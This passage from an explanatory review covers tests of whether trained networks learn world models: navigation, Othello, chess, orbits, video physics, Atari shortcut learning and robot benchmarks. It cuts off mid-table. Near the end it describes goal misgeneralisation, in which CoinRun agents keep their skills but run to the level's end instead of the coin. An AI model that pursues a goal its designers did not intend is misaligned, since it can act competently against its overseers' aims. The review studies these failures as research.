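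This estimate is rough. The paper's standard errors imply about 100 trips per setting, and if the true share of valid trips were 79% instead of 69%, the failure rate would be about 60%. The 10% column also suggests a lower rate, since 8% valid trips would imply a failure rate of about 60% per detour if each detour were equally likely to ruin a trip.

### Why random walks helped

The random-walk network is robust to detours even though its compression score is only 0.50, so a network can recover from wrong turns without a near-perfect compression score. Unlike shortest paths, its training routes are full of wrong turns. A random walk passes through every kind of intersection in every direction and still ends at its stated destination.

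Network size and the amount of data confound this comparison. The random-walk network has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 4.7 billion symbols, while the shortest-path network has 89 million parameters and learned from 120 million symbols. The noisy-path network helps to separate these explanations. It is as large as the random-walk network and processed about 8.4 billion symbols over five passes through its data, yet it did worse than the shortest-path network at the 1% detour rate. Size and training time therefore do not explain the difference, although the random-walk data set still contains almost three times as many symbols as the noisy-path data set.

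The same pattern appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The random-game network had a compression score of 0.98 and the championship network 0.00. Both produced only valid games when left undisturbed. When 1% of moves were replaced at random, 99% of the random-game network's games were valid, compared with 66% of the championship network's. At 10%, the figures were 97% and 5%. According to MIT's account, Vafa's explanation is that random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the network sees the full range of possible moves. But the random-game network also had over 100 times as many games to learn from, which could explain the difference too, and there is no intermediate Othello network to separate the two explanations.

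### A seating puzzle for language models

Vafa and colleagues adapted their tests to eight language models, including GPT-4, using a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. When the statements left only one possible arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle and the other models solved between 77% and 98%.

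In the compression test, a model received two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible. The researchers then asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with each list. GPT-4 gave the same answers for both lists on all five statements in 21% of states. The best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so in 53% of states according to the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a maximum below 40%. Distinction recall was between 0.18 and 0.57.

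This test is also strict, since a model fails with just one mismatch in five. If mismatches were independent, GPT-4's score would correspond to matching answers on about 73% of the individual statements, which is still poor for a puzzle with at most six arrangements. All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how current systems would do.

### How much depends on the threshold

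Lowering the acceptance threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the random-walk network's compression score from 0.46 (in the smaller sample used for this comparison) to 0.79, with distinction precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.97. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because many illegal moves pass the threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. This is convincing for the shortest-path network, whose recall stays below 0.3 throughout. For the random-walk network, whether it holds depends on how many errors a map can have and still count as coherent.

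The definition of recovery also requires the shortest-path network to give probability to legal turns that its training discouraged. A driver who knows the city perfectly and always takes the shortest route would almost never make a legal turn in the wrong direction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out the same problem in chess, where a network trained on good games cannot learn to separate illegal moves from merely bad ones. A low distinction recall may therefore partly reflect the network's policy rather than its map.

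The compression test is less open to this objection, because any sensible policy gives the same continuations for the same position and destination. But the researchers generated the two routes to each state with random walks, which are unlike anything in the shortest-path network's training data. The detour results are better evidence that this network is unreliable. They don't depend on the threshold or on the network's preferred routes, since any legal route to the destination counts as a success.

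### A good map and a lost position

A test of outputs can't show whether a network has a wrong map or has the right map but tracks its position on it incorrectly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and concluded that its map is highly accurate. They represented each intersection by the network's average activations there, minus the overall average. With these representations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new trips. They also fitted a linear function for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the current activations. These functions were right for 89% of moves from intersections not used in the fitting.

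As with Othello-GPT, they checked whether the network uses this information. In 200 cases, they edited its activations to move its represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted random intersections. They also found a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

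Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal moves to interference between intersections. The network stores about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger, and the network then outputs a move that is legal there. That move is often legal at the current intersection too, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations.

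The signal weakens most when the network has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This describes 0.1% of situations on trips like the training ones and 5.4% on routes between random pairs of intersections, where these situations account for 57% of illegal moves. They are rare in training because random walks double back so often that the typical destination is only nine moves from the origin. Adversarial detours lead to the same rare situations by repeatedly pushing the network away from its destination.

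To test this explanation, the researchers added the representation of the correct intersection after every move. The share of trips completed under 75% adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Early in training, another network scored 0.40 even though only 1.8% of its trips were free of illegal moves. So a low score can result from errors late in a long continuation, and a network that can barely navigate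 can get a middling score.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the map by a network's outputs, and the random-walk network does output illegal moves, whatever map it represents internally. The difference between losing track of position and having a wrong map matters more for repairing the network. If the network loses its position on long trips, training it on more long trips might help, but if the map itself were wrong, every route through the affected streets would be suspect.

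The internal evidence for the shortest-path network is consistent with the original verdict. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of its intersections with 90% accuracy. A trained probe was right much more often, in line with the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported. But editing activations along the probe's directions changed the network's moves less reliably than using the averages. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the network makes only weak use of the information.

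Other researchers have tried to improve the map by changing the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also train the network so that a small second network can predict its next internal state from the current one and the next symbol. They prove that if the network met both this objective and the usual one perfectly, each internal state would contain all the past information useful for predicting the future. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, this training made street connections easier to read, but completion under adversarial detours was 78.5%, compared with 77.5% for a network of the same size with ordinary training on the same random walks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better detour robustness on shortest-path data when a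 network learns to predict several moves at once, but it uses a detour rate of only 1%.

### Searching for failures in chess

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its restriction to finite automata. A later method, the inductive bias probe, instead examines what a network carries over to new tasks in the same world. Balogh and Jelasity still test sequences but need neither an automaton nor an acceptance threshold. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they search for one. An adversary plays White against the network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

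They trained 24 chess networks on six sets of games with four training objectives. The networks trained on the most data chose legal moves in at least 99.75% of test positions. But none of the 24 was sound, and the adversary forced most of them into an illegal move in nearly every game.

The adversarial detours from the Manhattan experiment were a weak test. They led a network with ordinary training on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 52% of games, compared with 67% for random moves and 97% for the targeted search. The random-walk network's success with detours in Manhattan therefore doesn't guarantee that it would withstand a search for its weak points.

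Balogh and Jelasity also found a much weaker link between probes and moves than the Othello studies did. When they chose White's moves to maximise a board probe's errors, the network often made fewer illegal moves than when White played at random. The chess and Othello results are not directly comparable, because the chess probes read only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues edited several layers, starting from the middle of the network.

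Random training data had no clear advantage in chess either. When White played random moves, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with only 11% for one trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. Part of the difference came from the openings, which Balogh and Jelasity had taken from each network's own training data. When they started games with 60 random legal moves instead, the Lichess network's failure rate rose to 50% under random play, and from about 38% to 86% under the targeted search. They suspect that this network had seemed sound because it tended to play good moves, which kept leading the game back to positions like those in its training data.

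## Accurate predictions without the underlying law

The tests on Manhattan, Othello and chess used only each network's training task, which was to continue a sequence. Knowing how an environment works should also help with other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this idea, and its main example comes from astronomy.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer can therefore fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and follow the curve to predict the next ones. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A planet's position and velocity, together with this force, determine where it goes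 next.

Kepler's method and Newton's law give the same predictions while the planets keep to their orbits, so an in-distribution test can't distinguish them. But suppose a spacecraft on an elliptical orbit fires its engine for a minute. The old ellipse no longer applies, and an astronomer using Kepler's method has to wait for enough new positions to fit another one. With Newton's law, the astronomer can predict the new path from just the craft's position and new velocity. The law also gives quantities other than position, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the craft.

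### The inductive bias probe

A learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave several open. If a network has learned a world model, then after a few examples of a new task it should prefer answers that depend only on the state. The inductive bias probe tests this for a postulated world model, which assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*. When the number of states is finite, the probe has four steps:

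1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw a small sample of inputs (100 in the experiments) and label each one according to its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this sample, which means continuing its training briefly on the new data, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new labels (100 times in the experiments) and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

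The score for respecting state, R-IB, is the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction. The score for distinguishing state, D-IB, is the share of different-state pairs that receive different predictions.

The six-intersection town gives an example with four inputs and two states. From A, the routes "east" and "south, east, north" both end at B, while "east, south" and "south, east" both end at E. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain labels for only "east" and "south, east". One network groups routes by where they end, and another groups them by their first move. The table lists their predictions for all four routes in the order above. It includes the two labelled routes to keep the example small.

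| Label of B | Label of E | Groups by place | Groups by first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both networks fit the labelled routes perfectly in every row. The first always gives the same answer for both routes to B, and for both routes to E, so its R-IB is 1. The second does so in only half the rows, so its R-IB is 0.5. D-IB is 0.5 for the first network and 0.25 for the second. A network whose answers depend only on where a route ends cannot have a D-IB above 0.5, because random labelling gives B and E the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 corresponds to an uninformative network. Neither score means much alone, as with compression and distinction in the Manhattan tests.

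### A network that predicts orbits

For the astronomy experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these symbols to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

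Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state. They then measured the distances between the fine-tuned networks' predictions for pairs of inputs, and compared them with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The distances did not match, and the networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

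The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations. It predicted the rest poorly. An oracle with the same labels did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled states, so the labels contained enough information to predict the other forces well.

The design of the tests largely answers one possible objection, that the size of the force can't be worked out from positions alone because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they included two labelled observations from every test system, and only the distance varied within a system.

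Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions in this larger test. With the oracle's predictions, the search found Newton's law in all five samples. With the network's predictions, it found a different formula each time, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) or *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁), and three of the five formulas omitted the distance. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. This goes beyond the evidence, because all the samples were drawn at random from the same set of the network's predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search could also give a different formula each time. The evidence for the failure to recover Newton's law is much stronger.

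Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attempted a version of the task without fine-tuning. Each received 450 positions of a planet in a solar system and the force at ten of them, described only as an "outcome", and had to predict the outcome at the rest. In the example prompt, the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212 at both labelled points shown, so an inverse-square law with a single constant would be enough to predict the others. Most of the models' answers were poor, even though such models are trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

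### Grouping boards by their legal moves

The same probe gave mixed results in two simpler worlds. In the first, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on this world. With five positions, every type's top prediction was always legal. Probe scores were high for short lines but fell as the line grew. At five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, had 0.78 and 0.92.

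In Othello, at least 99% of top predictions were legal moves, but R-IB ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 and D-IB from 0.61 to 0.80. Training on Othello games did not improve the transformer's scores. Its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained copy.

All five types of network were worse at distinguishing states with the same legal moves than states with different legal moves. On a line of five positions, for example, the middle three all allow the same moves, and two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. For the transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the reconstructions often contained wrong discs but still implied exactly the right legal moves.

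This simplification is reasonable for a network that only has to predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves may allow different moves later, and the Myhill–Nerode tests exploit this difference. But the network receives the whole game again before each prediction, so it can work out the new legal moves then. A new task that depends on every disc requires more than the legal next moves. The result is compatible with the finding that a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, because a network can contain information that doesn't guide how it learns something new.

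How well the scores predict performance on new tasks is less clear. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to answer three questions about the board, including which player has more discs, and report that networks with better probe scores did better. Their evidence is a set of correlations between performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), printed without signs. When recalculated from the paper's tables for all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations with accuracy have the same sizes (about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to perform worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme ratio. Training on Othello games also raised the transformer's accuracy on the disc-count question from 75% to 96%, although its probe scores did not improve. The network had evidently learned something useful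 about the board that the probe did not measure.

### How design choices changed the orbit result

A network might fail to learn Newton's law because transformers can't learn such laws, or because of choices made in this experiment. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the second possibility and identifies three such choices.

The first problem was the division of space into bins. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, in the released orbit network, the best linear function of these lists explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinate, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute *r*, let alone 1/*r*².

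In smaller experiments with sine waves, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33), where *D* is the number of training symbols and *V* the number of bins. Halving the number of bins therefore cut the unexplained share by about 60%, while doubling the data cut it by about 55%. But fewer bins also make the positions coarser, so prediction works best with an intermediate number of bins.

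Networks can avoid bins by using the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The original researchers had tried this and found it worked less well. This seems to be because small errors accumulate when a network continues from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

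Accurate predictions still did not lead to Newton's law. When the network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's law gives

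**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − Δ*t*² *GM* **r**ₜ/|**r**ₜ|³,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and the last is the effect of gravity.

This formula also shows why the result is less surprising than it may seem. A network that sees only two positions has to compute the last term to predict accurately, so it is almost guaranteed to represent the force. This was possible because every star in the simplified data had the same mass. In the original data, stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun, and the mass can't be determined from two positions. A network would need at least a third position to measure how strongly the path bends.

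Transformers can therefore avoid this failure, but training for accuracy doesn't correct it. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Anyone who chose between them by their in-distribution test scores would pick the one that fits an ellipse. Liu and colleagues suggest a network that has learned the local law would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They did not test this or run the inductive bias probe on their networks.

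### Video generators and simple physics

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour outside the training range more directly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest. For a ball at constant speed, a generator with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had a velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself. The error was 0.427 for speeds and sizes outside the range, which is a covariate shift because the laws of motion stay the same. Neither more data nor larger networks reduced this error consistently.

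The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator could make a slow ball reverse direction, although nothing had hit it. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape when the two matched different training examples.

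New combinations of familiar objects were easier. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations, and reserved 10 of these for testing. When they increased the training data from 6 combinations to 60, the share of test videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

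The form of the predictor also matters. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower errors on constant motion outside the training range with a method that represents a video as a program and learns from only 10 or 100 videos. A program that moves an object the same distance in every frame works at any speed.

Newer generators are trained on huge collections of real video, and tests usually state the physical conditions in the prompt. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators that animate a starting image. To measure gravity in a generated video, they replayed the scene in a simulator at many strengths of gravity and chose the one that best matched the motion. On physically correct videos, this method was off by 3.6%. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the gravity stated in the prompt and the gravity measured in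 the video was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten generators, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When prompted for the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²), MiniMax-H3, which had the lowest gravity error, produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², more than Earth's gravity.

The researchers also used pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes, such as a book sliding fast enough to tip a can onto a shelf and the same book sliding too slowly to do so. The best generator got both outcomes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged. Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall, since the automatic judgements agreed with human ones only 79% of the time.

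These tests don't isolate distribution shift as cleanly as the earlier ones. The generators' training ranges are unknown, and a generator might fail because it ignores numbers in a prompt, even if it can continue a fall when given the first frames. Some evidence suggests that generators do ignore these numbers. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted the older generator CogVideoX for gravity between 5 and 15 m/s². With one random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in generation), it produced about 11.4 m/s² whatever the request, and with another about 7.1 m/s². However, when they gave a different generator frames of the motion instead of a description, its videos did not match the requested gravity either. Many of the clips in this study contained no measurable motion.

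Other experiments test visible motion. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested nine video models with balls on drawn tracks and found that a ball's speed followed the local slope, but that no physical state carried forward from one part of the track to the next, whereas a real ball keeps the speed it gained on the way down. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested video models that take actions as input and found that they generalised to new situations more reliably for simple movements of rigid objects than for cloth folding or particle behaviour.

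Training data can reduce these failures. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on simulated videos with varied gravity, friction and speed, its errors also decreased for types of interaction missing from the training data. Pretraining on broad data before a specialised task can help too. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than pretrained ones, but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

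## Trained agents that fail on easier versions of their own task

The video generator that turned red squares into balls had trained on videos in which every red object was a ball. It relied on colour as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right. Agents trained by reinforcement learning pick up shortcuts too. Blüml and colleagues describe one in the Atari version of Pong. They take the term "shortcut learning" from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues on deep neural networks.

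### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the opponent misses. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the height of the ball, so the two heights closely match. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by copying the opponent's. This can work as well as tracking the ball as long as the opponent keeps following it, and an in-distribution test cannot distinguish the two strategies.

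Blüml and colleagues broke the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball in Pong by freezing the paddle whenever the ball travelled towards the agent. The ball moved as before, so an agent that tracked it would have played just as well. Six trained agents played both versions. On Pong's scale from −21 to 21, five fell from winning scores (between 5 and 20) to losing scores (between −13 and −18). The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

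Researchers often inspect a network with an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect its choice. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, point out that such a map does not show how the network uses those parts. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which might lead an observer to conclude that the agent understands the game. Yet an agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 when the opponent's paddle was frozen. The team also checked that freezing the paddle doesn't make the game harder to learn, and an agent trained against the frozen paddle scored 18.1.

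Researchers had altered Atari games before. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. "Schema Networks", a 2017 paper about a system that learns explicit rules about objects, changed the game's layout, for example by moving the paddle, and found that an ordinary deep-learning agent transferred poorly. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, did not carry its skill over to harder versions of its training games. Blüml and colleagues instead looked mainly for changes that would not lower people's scores, so that greater difficulty could not explain a failure.

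### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari, the tool used in these experiments, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so a researcher has to change the other. The method adds almost no computing time and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

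HackAtari offers more than 200 variations. The main experiment covers 17 games with one to four variations each. The full list contains 32 variations, though Blüml and colleagues give the total as 30 in one place.

Six agents learned directly from the screen. DQN and three related agents (C51, i-DQN and MDQN) estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate, while PPO and IMPALA adjust a policy directly. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. They then played 30 games of each version with no further training (zero-shot).

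The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 people who finished, because the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The paper also mentions 134 participants once, without explanation.

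The table shows average scores on the original game and the variation for two of the agents and for people.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: own boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: opponent's paddle freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
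| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues compute the change relative to random play:

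change = [(*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|

Here *M* is the player's score on the original game, *R* is the score of random play, and *M*′ and *R*′ are the same scores for the variation. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over random play shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%.

By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man (−37%) and Bank Heist (−5%). The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half on 10 games, and the other agents generally did worse. One of IMPALA's ten drops was in Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play would have earned about 90.

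Averaged over all 17 games, however, IMPALA still scored higher on the variations than professional game testers did on the original games. The testers would probably have done better on the easier versions. IMPALA's average also combines very high scores in some games with zeros in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method made it more robust, but they give conflicting descriptions of PPO's network, so the two agents may differ in their networks as well as their training methods.

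Another group of agents received information about objects, such as their positions or outlines, instead of the ordinary screen image. The most robust agent in this group, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree. Its normalised score fell by only 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-based agents, but many changes to how the games behaved did affect them. They all scored zero on the version of Kangaroo without enemies.

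### Why the comparison with people is uneven

The agents could not learn during the variations, while people had 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames, to learn from their mistakes. The researchers averaged only the middle half of each person's scores, so a poor first attempt would often not have affected the result. Some participants, unlike the agents, may also have been told about the change in advance. The sample instructions for Freeway include the sentence "All cars are stopped", although the consent form mentions "unknown changes" and participants later had to identify the modification.

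Everyone played the original version first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The estimates are also imprecise, with eight or nine people per game. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions are clearly separated in only six of the 13 games where people improved. Since the same people played both versions, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, but they leave the size of many gains uncertain. In Asterix, people scored 15 times as much on the variation, but random play also scored over nine times as much, which suggests that each success earned more points.

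People often started with low scores. In Boxing they did worse than random play on both versions, so their stable score isn't evidence that they kept a skill when the game changed. Against Pong's frozen paddle, they scored −12, hardly better than PPO's −15. Blüml and colleagues titled their paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, but they measured changes in score, and the scores of people who had learned little could not fall far.

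Agents can learn most of the variations when trained on them. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO from scratch on nine variations, and on seven it reached or came close to the score of an agent trained and tested on the original. This took 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. A fairer comparison with people would let a trained agent continue learning for 54,000 frames, or use only the first game each person played on the variation.

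### Unfamiliar images and wrong strategies

The agents may have failed because their strategies were wrong or because they could no longer recognise the objects on the screen. Some of the variations help distinguish between these explanations.

Changing colours leaves the rules and the best strategy unchanged. In Boxing, all six agents scored between 77 and 99 on the original, but about the same as random play when their own boxer turned red. PPO receives greyscale images, so it saw only a different shade of grey. In River Raid, new colours reduced the scores of the five agents tested from over 11,000 to under 750, below random play's 1,476. By contrast, one object-based agent scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. The screen-based agents' failures therefore show that their perception was fragile, but are not evidence that they had misunderstood boxing.

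In Breakout, PPO scored 413 when only the bricks turned red, slightly more than on the original game. It scored 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. The agent therefore failed because the change affected the two objects it has to locate to play, not merely because the image was unfamiliar.

The frozen paddle in Pong is much better evidence of a wrong strategy because every object keeps its usual appearance. Only the combination of positions is unusual, with the opponent's paddle far above or below the ball. The paddle cannot affect a ball that is already on its way to the agent, so if the paddle's position makes the agent lose, the agent must depend on something that should not matter. It may be copying the paddle's height, or the unusual combination may disturb its ability to locate the ball.

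Freeway has two versions in which all the cars stand still. In one, called "stop all cars edge", they apparently stand at the edge of the screen. MDQN, PPO and C51 crossed the road between 34 and 40 times there, more often than in the original game. In the other version, the one in the table, some cars stand elsewhere, and the same three agents averaged fewer than eight crossings. So the lack of movement alone did not make them fail. They may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which makes sense in traffic but leaves them stuck if the car never moves. This cannot be the whole explanation, because IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 11 crossings in the first version and 35 in the second.

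### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

An agent can also fail without losing its skill. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, but Langosco and colleagues (2022) then placed it elsewhere. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities under a distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

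Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward on every training level, so the agents could not learn from the training data which goal the designers intended. CoinRun automatically generates levels with different layouts and graphics, but this variety did not help because the coin was at the end of every training level.

The share of coins collected does not distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill. An agent that can no longer recognise obstacles misses the coin, and so does one that jumps over every obstacle and runs past the coin. To tell them apart, a tester has to record something else, such as how often the agent reaches the end of the level. If the agent still reaches the end, moving the coin cannot have broken its perception of the obstacles. The difference matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more than one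 that has stopped functioning.

Kangaroo is a less clear case. The player guides a mother kangaroo up to her joey and earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. In the easier version, which has no monkeys or coconuts, she can climb safely, but all six screen-based agents scored below 100. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that prefer fighting to rescuing the joey as having the wrong goal. That goal may not match the game's story, but the agents were pursuing the reward they had been given, which includes points for punching.

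A simpler explanation for the zero scores, from Delfosse and colleagues, is that the agents had never experienced the reward for reaching the joey. Even PPO agents trained on the safe version scored zero. When the monkeys disappear, an agent that has never learned to climb to the joey loses its only source of points. The same may be true of Seaquest, where the agents earned their points in the original game by shooting enemies. People scored 12,192 without any enemies, so there were still other ways to earn points.

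### Robot arms in altered scenes

Robot policies have similar weaknesses. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises this benchmark because its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from imperceptible changes in the objects' starting positions. Success rates above 90% on LIBERO are therefore in-distribution results.

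For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, each changing one of seven factors: the position of the main camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, or the layout of objects. *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, reports results for several more recent policies on the same tests. The table gives success rates in per cent for three policies from each paper. The last column covers all seven kinds of change.

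| Policy | Source | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Layout | All changes |
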